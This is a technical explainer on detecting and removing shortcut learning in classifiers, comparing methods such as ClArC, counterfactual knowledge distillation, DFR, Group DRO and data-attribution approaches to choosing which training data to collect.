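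The same thing can happen in a network without sharp corners. A small change $\delta$ moves the output by about $\nabla F\cdot\delta$ and the gradient by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. Someone who wants to alter the heatmap but keep the prediction looks for a $\delta$ that makes $\nabla F\cdot\delta$ close to zero and $H\delta$ large. In an image of 10,000 pixels, holding one output constant rules out only one of 10,000 independent directions, which leaves many choices of $\delta$.

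The gradient is correct at both points in the table. When $x_1$ is slightly larger, tiny changes to $x_2$ have no effect. But it would be a mistake to infer from one heatmap that the model relies on $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. In an audit, someone who supplies both the test images and the heatmaps could exploit this by altering the images until a watermark no longer stood out in the heatmaps.

One remedy is to average the gradient over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does. With random noise of about 0.1 on each input, the averaged gradient in the example is 0.53 and 0.47 at the first point and 0.47 and 0.53 at the second, so the sudden switch disappears. Each copy requires another pass through the model. With 50 copies the scores still have a random error of about 0.07, so a user needs several hundred copies to distinguish scores as close as these. The averaged gradient also reflects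 how the model behaves around an input, which can blur a cue that matters only at that exact point. Shapley values were stable in the example without this averaging, but for images they require far more runs of the model.

The other remedies change the model. Developers can add a penalty on large gradients to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\lambda\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

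This also reduces the worst-case change in the output, but each training step takes perhaps two or three times as much computation because it has to differentiate the gradient itself. Heatmaps may still be unstable, since software usually scales each one to its brightest pixel and a pattern of small gradients can still move from one place to another. Adversarial training instead searches for the worst small change to each example and trains on the altered version. A one-step search roughly doubles the computation needed for training, and a ten-step search multiplies it by about eleven.

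Both kinds of training often lower accuracy on ordinary test data. If part of that accuracy came from background noise, as it did for one of the diffraction networks, a lower score may be a sign of progress. For a model that cannot be retrained, the easiest precaution is to recompute the heatmap on a few slightly altered copies of the image and distrust any highlight that moves. If a highlight stays in place, the developer can edit the suspected cue and measure how the model's output changes, a test that an unstable heatmap cannot distort.

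## Removing a shortcut when counterexamples are few

Once a test has confirmed a shortcut, the most reliable fix is to train on many counterexamples, but a team may have only a few, such as the twenty in the thousand-image dataset. The team can instead change the training data, the network's internal representation of each image, or the objective that training minimises. Explanation methods can help with all three by finding a direction in the representation space that corresponds to the watermark, or by producing new images that show the watermark without its usual class or the class without the watermark.

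### Projecting out or penalising a direction

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced a family of methods called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). The methods start from a unit-length concept activation vector $v$ for the cue, at a layer the developer picks.

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) then adds a step after that layer, which replaces the activations $a$ of every image with

$$a'=(I-vv^{\top})\,a+vv^{\top}z$$

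where $I$ is the identity matrix and $z$ is the average activation of the unmarked images. The first term removes whatever lies along the watermark direction. The second puts back the amount that is typical of an unmarked image, so unmarked images should hardly change. If the watermark occurs in only one class, the network may need no further training. Otherwise the developer fine-tunes the layers after the projection and keeps the earlier ones fixed.

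Suppose a layer has two activations, one that tracks the watermark and one that tracks the core feature. With $v=(1,0)$ and $z=(1,3)$, a watermarked image at $(5,2)$ moves to $(1,2)$, as the developer wants. If noise tilts $v$ to $(0.8,0.6)$, the image instead moves to about $(2.9,0.4)$, which keeps much of the watermark signal and loses most of the core feature.

Such errors are common when the vector comes from a linear classifier. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde et al., 2023) added known artefacts to images and used the average change in activations as the true direction against which to compare vectors from different methods. Covariance-based vectors had a similarity above 90% to the true direction, while those from linear classifiers stayed below 60%.

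Even an accurate projection applies to every class alike. Snow may be a shortcut for "wolf" but a core feature of "ski slope", and P-ClArC would remove it for both. Dreyer and colleagues therefore proposed Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which leaves the activations alone and fine-tunes the network with an extra penalty:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\lambda\,\big(\nabla_a F(a)\cdot v\big)^2$$

$F(a)$ is the class score that the later layers compute from the activations, and the term in brackets is the rate at which that score changes along the watermark direction. If training reduces the rate from 3 to 0.5, the penalty falls from $9\lambda$ to $0.25\lambda$. The network can still represent the watermark but learns not to respond to it. The developer can limit the penalty to one class. The layers up to the chosen one have to stay fixed, since $v$ might otherwise stop representing the watermark. Penalties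 on pixel gradients work similarly but need someone to mark where the cue is, which is impossible for a colour cast.

### Adding counterfactual examples

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) changes the data instead. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, describe a loop between a network and a teacher, who would normally be an expert in the subject. In its current form it has four steps:

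1. For each training image, an image generator produces a counterfactual example, a realistic altered copy that the network assigns to the other class.
2. The teacher compares the copy with the original and decides whether the core feature has changed.
3. If it has not, the copy joins the training data with the original label. If it has, the developer discards the copy.
4. The developer fine-tunes the network on the enlarged dataset and repeats the loop if necessary.

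If a network relies on the watermark, the easiest way to change its answer for an unmarked image of class A to "B" is to add a watermark. The teacher sees that the object is unchanged, so the edited copy becomes a new watermarked image of class A. The 490 unmarked A images could yield hundreds of these counterexamples, while the original dataset had ten. The teacher doesn't have to know that the watermark is the problem, and the method works even if the dataset has no counterexamples. Later versions of the method leave out copies whose core feature did change, because most of them fall into groups that are already large.

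Ordinary validation accuracy can't show when to stop, so CFKD uses *feedback accuracy*. It makes counterfactual examples from validation images and measures the share in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. If the teacher accepts 60 of 200 examples before the correction and 170 of 200 after it, feedback accuracy rises from 30% to 85%.

The idea came from a project to count follicles in rat ovaries. Pathologists distinguish growing follicles from primordial ones, which are at an earlier stage, by their layers of cells. Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation did not highlight those layers or reveal what the network used instead. Counterfactual examples changed the size of the follicle, which revealed that the network used size. The comparison isn't quite fair to heatmaps, since they explained an object detector and the counterfactual examples explained a separate classifier.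 Still, a heatmap has no obvious way to show size, because size is a property of the whole outline.

### Two baselines that use no explanations

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only a network's last layer, on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. It is based on a finding in Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had its usual background. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on test images with mixed backgrounds but 94% when plain grey replaced the backgrounds. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%. The first network had evidently learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

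That network was pretrained on millions of everyday photographs, which may have already taught it about birds. But Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same with small networks trained from scratch on composite images, except when the cue predicted the label perfectly and the core feature was far harder to learn. They also found that DFR works much better when it uses images the network has not seen in training.

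Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) changes the objective. Instead of the average error, it lowers the error of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\left[L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right]$$

$L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$, and $n_g$ is the group's size. The second term gives small groups extra priority. With $C=1$, it adds 0.35 for a group of 8 images and 0.05 for a group of 392. In practice, the algorithm trains on all groups at once and repeatedly raises the weight of groups with a high loss.

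This can fail when a large network memorises the 8 images, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO failed on such networks until they added a strong penalty on large weights or stopped training early. With those measures, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one text task and two image tasks.

### A comparison with eight images per rare group

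In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared these five methods on the datasets they had used to test SpRAy. Eight of the nine settings had 800 training images, with 8 in each rare group, and 200 validation images, with 2 in each rare group. The symmetric settings had two rare groups and the asymmetric ones had one. The ninth setting, ovarian follicles, had 93 training images in its smallest group. The researchers trained one network per setting and applied every method to it. DFR, Group DRO and both ClArC methods received the true group labels, which CFKD does not need.

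Each cell gives the average accuracy and then the worst-group accuracy, in per cent:

| Setting | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
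| Breast tissue, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Breast tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean of all nine settings | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

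CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine settings and was the only method that clearly raised average accuracy on the blond-hair task. Its lead was smaller in worst-group accuracy, where it came first in four settings and RR-ClArC came first in three. P-ClArC did no better than Group DRO on that measure, so using explanations did not guarantee an advantage.

The two leading methods, RR-ClArC and CFKD, clearly failed on the asymmetric tissue images. Neither changed average accuracy, and CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The other three methods all raised average accuracy to over 80%. Delzer and Bender looked at the images CFKD had generated and found nothing obviously wrong. Some changed the cell structure and others the colour cast, as expected. But only a pathologist can judge whether such images are realistic, so they did not know what to fix.

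DFR did poorly with 8 images per group because it had only 32 images to train on, and in most settings the network had already memorised all of them. The loss was therefore almost zero, which left almost nothing to correct. On the follicles, where DFR had 372 images and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, DFR came second.

All of this assumes that someone has labelled the groups. When the labels came from SpRAy's clustered heatmaps instead, average accuracy changed as follows:

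| Method | Coloured squares, symmetric | Smiling faces, symmetric | Ovarian follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 52.1 → 52.1 | 57.5 → 54.0 | 82.7 → 76.1 |
| Group DRO | 61.3 → 64.2 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 79.2 → 73.5 |
| P-ClArC | 78.6 → 76.1 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 76.6 → 78.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 79.6 → 86.8 | 68.7 → 57.0 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

On the follicles, RR-ClArC scored below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. Over the five settings where SpRAy gave usable labels, the mean loss was between 0.8 and 3.9 points, depending on the method. These averages understate the problem because they leave out the other four settings, where a developer without labels could not have used these methods at all. Some of the changes are also noise. For example, RR-ClArC gained 7 points on the squares, even though SpRAy's labels there were almost identical to the true ones.

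### What may have favoured the winner

The teacher in the comparison was an "oracle", a second network trained on a version of the data without the spurious correlation, rather than a human expert. Bender, Anders and colleagues had themselves called such a teacher unsuitable for real use, because anyone who had the unbiased data should train on it. CFKD thus used information that a developer with few counterexamples doesn't have. The other methods had the advantage of true group labels, but labels for 8 images help much less than a network trained on balanced data. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025), which uses CFKD when one class is rare, also relied on oracles in its experiments.

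The best evidence about human teachers is a small test in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025). A network improved when its teacher was a person, an oracle or a program given the location of the core feature, and it improved most with the oracle. Random answers reduced the network to guessing, so the gains came from the teacher's judgement and not just from the extra images. But this test used the coloured squares, which anyone can judge. A pathologist who is unsure about some of the generated follicles would add wrong labels, and nobody has measured how much harm that does.

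Judging the counterfactuals would also take considerable work. Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactual examples for each of the 1,000 images, so a person would have had 4,000 pairs to judge, which would take about 11 hours at ten seconds each. Labelling 4,000 new images from the same biased source would yield only about 80 counterexamples, so the effort may well be worthwhile if the generator is good, but often it isn't. When Bender, Delzer and colleagues tried three older generators in place of their own, only one improved the network on the squares, and none did on the tissue images. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* propose a faster generator, and the first also describes grouping the images in advance to replace the human teacher.

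Delzer and Bender had DFR reuse training images, which its inventors advise against. They did this because setting images aside would have weakened the original network for every method, and giving DFR extra images would have been unfair to the others. That is reasonable for a comparison, but it makes DFR's 68.8% an unreliable forecast for a team that can set aside a few hundred balanced images.

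The two validation images per rare group mattered most for the ClArC methods, because the researchers tried many settings of each and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. A model that is right on only 40% of images in the rare groups still has a 2.6% chance ($0.4^4$) of getting all four rare validation images right, so a search through 200 such models would find about five that do. On the follicles, which had more validation images, the search still picked a P-ClArC model with 76.6% average accuracy on the test set. Changing only how it computed the vector would have given 81.1%. CFKD avoided the problem by using feedback accuracy, which came from the oracle, so the oracle gave it a second advantage.

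Sidney Bender, one of the 2026 paper's two authors, had introduced CFKD, and both had worked on the 2025 paper. Most of the 2025 results for CFKD, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and Group DRO match the 2026 ones to the decimal, so the two papers are not independent confirmation. The DFR results differ. On the follicles, DFR scored 73.3% in 2025, the lowest of the five methods, and 82.7% in 2026, the second highest. However, the tuning if anything disadvantaged CFKD, which ran with close to its default settings while the ClArC methods had extensive searches.

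CFKD's lead may also shrink with better networks than the small one trained from scratch in the 2026 comparison. The 2025 paper also tested UNI, a large network already trained on tissue images, on the symmetric tissue data. With the small network, CFKD raised average accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, against 71.9% for DFR. With UNI and a new last layer, CFKD raised it from 70.6% to 75.2%, against 73.6% for DFR, so its lead fell from about 7 points to less than 2. This matters because few teams today would train a medical classifier from scratch.

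### Why switching off a few neurons may not be enough

If a handful of neurons carried the shortcut, a developer could switch them off and skip the retraining, much as SHIFT switches off features in a language model. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, tried this on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training set had a coloured calibration patch next to them, and none of the malignant ones did. For each neuron in the layer before the output, the researchers made heatmaps for 50 images and measured how much of the highlighted area lay on the patch:

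$$s_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{|\,\text{area highlighted for neuron } i\,\cap\,\text{patch in image } j\,|}{|\,\text{area highlighted for neuron } i\,|}$$

Switching off every neuron with a score above 0.7 raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%. DFR, which here had enough balanced data, raised it to 71% by setting 80% of the last layer's weights to zero, yet the average score of the neurons fell only from 0.40 to 0.39. DFR improved the combination of neurons without removing those that respond to the patch.

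Many neurons had middling scores and responded to the patch in some images and the lesion in others. Le and colleagues also searched the entire network for connections that handle the patch and cut them. The network then treated malignant lesions about equally with and without a patch, but its accuracy on those without one fell from 57% to 49%, so the connections had evidently also carried information about malignancy. Pruning can work on a larger scale. One method removed 48% of the neurons throughout the network and reached 73% in the worst group. In a vision transformer, a network that can relate any part of an image to any other, the researchers found no clear set of patch neurons to remove, but their score depends on heatmaps and may have missed some.

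In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) divided each network into six blocks of layers and, without using heatmaps, trained some blocks on biased data while training the others on clean data. One test used small photographs of ten kinds of object, each with a handwritten digit in the corner that almost always matched the class. An 18-layer network had an error rate of 4.3% after clean training and 25.3% after biased training.

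Training only the fifth block on clean data removed 66% of those extra errors, and training only the fourth removed 46%. The figures for the six blocks add up to about 144%, so their effects overlap and the shortcut is not confined to one block. Training any one block on biased data and the rest on clean data brought back no more than about 5% of the extra errors.

The last layer is a special case because training it alone on clean data, with the other five blocks trained on biased data, removed 76% of the extra errors. The figure was 67% on Waterbirds and 80% on the blond-hair task. This fits the idea behind DFR, but the last layer had a full-sized clean dataset to learn from, not 32 images. The remaining errors came from core features that the earlier blocks had not preserved, which a new last layer cannot recover. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed,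 Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore retrained the classifier on features selected from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

Where a network encodes the cue depends mostly on the dataset and the type of network. In the 18-layer network, the fifth block accounted for 16% of the encoding of the digits but 65% of that of gender. This makes it hard to choose a layer for the ClArC methods in advance. P-ClArC worked best on the coloured squares right after the first layer, as one might expect for a cue as simple as brightness. On the blond-hair task, the best position on the test set was the fourth in the symmetric version and the sixth in the asymmetric one, although both versions had the same cue and network design.

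## Choosing which data to collect next

The repairs in the last section make the most of the counterexamples a team already has. A team that can still spend money on data also has to decide which unlabelled examples to label, which kinds of new examples to collect, and whether dropping some existing examples would help. Training-data attribution can inform all three decisions, because each depends on how a model's performance would change if certain examples counted for more or less in training.

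### Scoring sources of data

Give every training example $k$ a weight $w_k$, which is 1 if the example counts fully in training and 0 if it does not count at all. Let $M(\mathbf w)$ be the performance of the resulting model on a small *target set*, which consists of labelled examples from the setting where the team will use the model. The score of an example is the rate at which performance changes with its weight. The score of a source $s$ is the average over $D_s$, the examples that the team has collected from it so far:

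$$I_k=\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_k},\qquad U(s)=\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{k\in D_s} I_k$$

Influence functions are one way to estimate $I_k$, and some newer methods differentiate through the whole training run instead. If new examples from a source resemble the old ones, $U(s)$ estimates how much one more would help. The team collects a batch from the source with the highest $U(s)$, retrains the model and recomputes the scores.

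Suppose the team with the thousand-image dataset can get more images from three places: the original source, an archive of watermarked images of class A, and a photographer who supplies unmarked images of class B. It buys five images from each as a sample. The five from the archive have scores of 9, 7, 6, 5 and 3, measured in thousandths of the loss on the target set, so the archive's score is 6. The rest of these invented scores are:

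| Source | At the start | After 50 images from the archive | After 50 more from the photographer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Archive | 6.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Photographer | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 |

The team first buys 50 images from the archive. The model learns from them most of what it can learn from watermarked A images, and the archive's score falls to 1.5. If the team still relied on the first scores, it would buy another 50 images from the archive, which would lower the loss by at most about 50 × 0.0015 = 0.075, whereas 50 images from the photographer could lower it by up to 0.2.

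Scores need recomputing because a derivative describes only the effect of small changes to the current dataset. The archive's score drops as the images arrive, so even the first batch would lower the loss by less than the predicted 0.3. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that the examples that most influenced a language model in the past need not be the ones to show it next.

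The example also assumes a target set with equal numbers from the four groups. If the team had drawn the target set from the original source, the watermark would match the label in 98 of every 100 target images. Images that teach the model to ignore the watermark would then raise the loss on most of the target set and could get negative scores, which would lead the team to buy data that strengthens the shortcut. The target set has to come from a source where the shortcut does not hold, or at least include enough examples where the cue and label disagree.

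### Demonstrations for a robot

Robots can learn a task by imitating demonstrations, which people usually give by steering the robot remotely. This is slow, and it may be impractical in the place where the robot will eventually work, such as a customer's home. Dass, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *GUILD*, describe a system that decides which demonstrations to collect in other rooms. It works in a loop:

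1. A vision-language model, GPT-5.2, sees a video of the target task and the available rooms and objects, and proposes practice tasks.
2. People collect a few demonstrations of each practice task. In simulation, a script does this.
3. The system trains the network that controls the robot and scores every demonstration by how much extra weight on it would lower the network's error on a few demonstrations of the target task.
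4. It averages the scores for each practice task, requests a batch of demonstrations of the best one, and returns to step 3.
5. Every few rounds, the vision-language model sees how the practice tasks rank and proposes new ones.

The error in step 3 serves as a proxy for the success rate, because measuring success would require running the robot in the target room after every batch.

The simulated tests used three target tasks in household scenes, with 16 other scenes for collecting data. Over 30 rounds of 10 or 20 demonstrations, the data GUILD collected gave success rates of 68.2%, 69.6% and 56.9%. GUILD matched or beat the best alternative at every number of demonstrations. Choosing practice tasks at random did much worse. Collecting equally from all of GPT-5.2's proposals did far better than random, so a good part of the benefit comes from sensible proposals.

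Eight roboticists, with experience ranging from one year to more than five, planned data collection with the same budget. On average, their plans did about as well as collecting equally from the proposals, and worse than GUILD. Someone who planned well for one task often did not for another.

The physical tests used six mock-up kitchens, bathrooms and offices and four target tasks, such as putting a cup in a sink or putting a towel in a drawer and closing it. With the same number of demonstrations, GUILD improved average performance by about 25% over collecting equally from the proposals. It also had a higher average than two roboticists with four to five years' experience, though two experts are a small sample. The researchers ran each trained network only 20 times per task, which gives a success rate near 50% a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the averages are more reliable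 than the results for single tasks.

In another test, GUILD could choose only from existing demonstrations of 49 tasks. A network trained on its selection did better than one trained on the entire collection, even though the collection included demonstrations from the target room. More data can therefore make a robot worse at a particular job if most of the data is about something else.

The scores predicted success fairly well on two of the three tasks. Dass and colleagues compared the average score of each simulated dataset with the resulting success rate and found rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.78 on those two tasks. The correlation was −0.23 on the third, where success rates differed little between datasets. The choice of vision-language model also mattered. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered success by 17 points on one task and raised it by 7 on another.

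Equal budgets here mean equal numbers of demonstrations and don't account for the computing time spent on scoring. Each round of scoring took 10 to 15 minutes on four graphics processors, while people took 15 to 30 minutes to collect a physical batch. Scoring is probably worthwhile when an operator's time is expensive. In simulation, where a script produces a batch in a few minutes, the same computing time could have produced many more demonstrations. None of the tasks had a planted shortcut, so the GUILD results are evidence about data efficiency in general.

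### Which rows of a table to label

Choosing which examples to label is harder in one respect, because an example's score depends on its label, which is not yet known. *TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan et al., 2026) studies this problem for tabular foundation models, which take labelled rows as part of their input and predict the label of a new row without further training. The labelled rows serve as a training set but never change the model's parameters, so ordinary influence functions do not apply.

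TICDA instead fits a small linear model to the network's internal representations of the rows and computes influences in that model. The influence of a labelled row $i$ on a target row $q$ is

$$s_{iq}=\big(m_q^{\top}H^{-1}m_i\big)\,\big(r_q\cdot r_i\big)$$

Here $m$ is a row's representation, $r$ is the linear model's error on that row, and $H$ is a matrix computed from all the labelled rows. The score is high when the network represents the two rows similarly and the linear model errs in the same direction on both. In that case, giving row $i$ more weight also reduces the error on row $q$. For an unlabelled row, TICDA tries every possible label, computes how much adding the row with that label would lower the error on a labelled validation set, and keeps the largest reduction.

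The researchers compared TICDA with random choice and with *uncertainty sampling*, which labels the examples that the model is least sure about. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted class probabilities. Each run began with 32 labelled rows and continued until half of the available rows had labels. The results are balanced accuracies, which give every class equal importance, averaged over the whole run:

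| Method | Full budget (27 datasets) | Up to 512 labels (23 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.23% | 66.38% |
| Entropy | 67.56% | 67.51% |
| TICDA | 68.35% | 69.02% |

TICDA's lead over entropy sampling is statistically significant but small, at 0.8 and 1.5 points. The comparison also favours TICDA, because it uses a validation set a fifth of the size of the final budget. Those labels do not count towards the budget, and the other methods do not use them. With a final budget of 2,000 labels, TICDA would start with 400 extra labels when the other methods had only 32 in total, which may be why its lead is larger early on. A fairer test would add those 400 rows to entropy sampling's labelled set. Entropy sampling needs no validation set, and over the full budget it achieved more than half of TICDA's gain over random choice.

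In an earlier attempt, *Data Shapley Valuation for Efficient Batch Active Learning* (Ghorbani, Zou and Esteva, 2021) computed Shapley values for training examples instead of pixels. An example's value is its average effect on accuracy when it is added to subsets of the other examples. Retraining a deep network for so many subsets would take too much computation, so the method computes the values for a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features. It then trains a regression model to predict the values of unlabelled images, keeps the top 10 to 30%, and uses a standard method to pick a varied batch from those.

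On clean image collections, this made selection 2.6 to 8 times faster but hardly changed accuracy. On a standard set of small photographs, accuracy rose from 86.2% to 86.4% with one selection method and fell from 87.8% to 87.2% with another. The method did raise accuracy when the images were noisy or had been carelessly gathered by web search, mainly by filtering out bad images.

That strength could be a weakness for a team whose model has learned a shortcut. Ghorbani and colleagues give an example in which one class consists of a large cluster and a small one. The points in the small cluster get low values because they make a simple classifier less accurate, and the method improves accuracy by discarding them. The ten watermarked images of class A are also a small cluster that contradicts a simple rule. If the validation images had the same skew as the training set, the filter might remove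 the images the team needs.

### Turning a confirmed shortcut into a collection order

A team that has confirmed a shortcut knows to collect examples in which the cue and the label disagree. For the watermark, these are marked images of A and unmarked images of B. For the pneumonia network that recognised hospitals, they are pneumonia scans from hospitals where the disease is rare and healthy scans from hospitals where it is common. If nobody can find such cases, the team may have to generate counterfactual examples instead.

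The team should order images of both classes from every new source. If all the marked A images came from one archive, the model could learn to use that archive's image style as a new shortcut for predicting class A, much as a model could predict a COVID-19 diagnosis from which of the two collections an X-ray came from. The team should also keep some of the new images for testing.

When the cue is unknown but unlabelled examples are plentiful, uncertainty sampling can find counterexamples by itself. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) chose the examples for which the model's most likely class had the lowest probability. On Waterbirds, this method selected far more birds on unusual backgrounds than random choice did. It reached random choice's final accuracy with a fifth as many labels, and its own final accuracy was 11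 points higher. The savings were smaller on photographs in which people usually appeared with buildings and rarely with trees, where random choice needed 1.6 times as many labels.

This worked only for networks already trained on a large collection of photographs. For networks trained from scratch, uncertainty sampling gave no benefit or did harm, probably because a model must detect both the bird and the background before a conflict between them can make it unsure. Tamkin and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could separate the combinations of bird and background much better using the pretrained networks' features, which fits this explanation. Similarly, a network that relies only on the watermark is confidently wrong about a marked image of class A, so uncertainty sampling would not select that image.

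Finding counterexamples does not guarantee that a model will learn much from them. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started with 4,500 labelled examples and added 500 in batches of 100. On average, 35.8% of the examples that uncertainty sampling picked were counterexamples, compared with 3.6% for random choice. On pictures that combine a digit and an object, accuracy on counterexamples was 40.6% with uncertainty sampling and 25.4% with random choice. On toxic online comments, the two methods were nearly equal, at 40.3% and 40.1%.

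The new examples make up only a tenth of the final dataset, so they contribute only a tenth of the average loss, and a large network can memorise them. Chew and Wang therefore keep each new batch separate from the old data. For a single batch, their training objective is

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{old}}(\theta)+L_{\text{new}}\big(\theta-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\big)$$

The second term is the loss on the new batch after one training step, of size $\eta$, on the old data. Lowering it favours parameters for which learning from the old data also helps with the new examples. With the same uncertainty sampling, accuracy on counterexamples rose to 53.3% on the pictures and 58.0% on the comments. The main comparison is with mixing the new examples into the old ones, so some of the gain may come from giving the new batch more weight. Each added batch also increases the computation needed for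 every training step.

### How many counterexamples are enough

The number of counterexamples needed depends on how hard the core feature is to learn. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) compared two text datasets of nearly 400,000 examples each. It reported 727 clear counterexamples in MNLI, where shared words usually mean that one sentence entails the other, and 247 in a collection of question pairs from Quora, where questions with the same words usually mean the same thing.

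| Model | Inference, 727 counterexamples | Question pairs, 247 counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT, base size | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT, large | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa, large | 77.1% | 39.5% |

The figures are accuracies on test sets designed to mislead a model that relies on shared words. Pretrained models learned a good deal from the 727 inference examples but almost nothing from the 247 question pairs. The researchers then removed the counterexamples from MNLI, starting with the pairs that shared the most words. Removing 6.4% of the data this way lowered accuracy almost to chance for most of the pretrained models, while removing as many random examples did no harm. That 6.4% is about 25,000 sentence pairs, far more than 727, so the counterexamples that shared fewer words had probably helped too.

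The two tasks differ in difficulty as well as in their number of counterexamples (727 against 247). When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on examples like those in the two test sets, all soon reached 100% on the inference examples, which came from a few templates. On the question pairs, they struggled to reach 90% even with almost 12,000 examples. A team can run this test on a small sample before ordering a large set. Training time also matters. BERT's ordinary validation accuracy levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on the misleading sentences kept rising until about the tenth. A team that stops training when ordinary accuracy levels off may therefore lose some of the benefit of the counterexamples it paid for.

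A few counterexamples may greatly reduce a network's reliance on a simple visual cue. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes a network with a planted shortcut, a small patch correlated with the class "automobile". Adding the patch to pictures of other things changed 33.5% of the network's answers, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. Further training with at most 200 counterexamples, mixed with ordinary images, lowered this to about 10.1%, still about eight times the clean network's rate, and raised accuracy on automobiles from 48.3% to 80.5%. Subtler cues take more counterexamples. Achara and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans kept rising as counterexamples went from 10% to 40% of the training set.

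### Dropping examples that do harm

The simplest way to balance a dataset is to delete examples at random from the large groups, which can waste most of the data. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, delete only the examples that hurt the weaker groups. They estimate $\tau_{g,i}$, the effect of training example $i$ on the model's performance in group $g$, and combine the groups in one score:

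$$A_i=\frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau_{g,i}}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

The loss $\ell_g$ is higher for groups where the model does badly, so those groups get more weight. For example, two groups with losses of 2 and 0.1 get weights of 0.87 and 0.13. An example that helps the easy group by 3 and hurts the hard one by 1 scores 0.13 × 3 − 0.87 × 1 = −0.48. The method drops every example with a negative score and trains a new model on the rest.

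One test was to tell young faces from old ones in a dataset of 50,000 photographs where most of the young people were women and most of the old people were men. Balancing the groups would have meant deleting 30,000 photographs. D3M needed to delete only about 10,000. Worst-group accuracies on this and two other tasks were:

| Method | Group labels it needs | Age | Blond hair | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
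| Standard training | None | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% |
| D3M, automatic version | None | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% |
| D3M | Validation set | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% |
| DFR | Validation set | 70.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| Random deletion to balance groups | Training and validation sets | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% |

D3M did about as well as methods that need group labels for the whole training set. Some of its gain may have little to do with the shortcut, because many of the photographs with the worst scores had labelling errors, such as platinum blond hair recorded as grey. TICDA can clean data in a similar way. When Benihaddadene and colleagues deliberately corrupted 40% of the labels, the networks did better with up to half of the rows removed than with all of them.

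The scores take a lot of computation because Jain and colleagues averaged them over 100 models, each trained on half of the data. DFR needs far less. It came within about 5 points of D3M on age and within 2 on blond hair, and it beat D3M on Waterbirds. Deleting examples cannot add missing cases, so it does not help a team that has no counterexamples.

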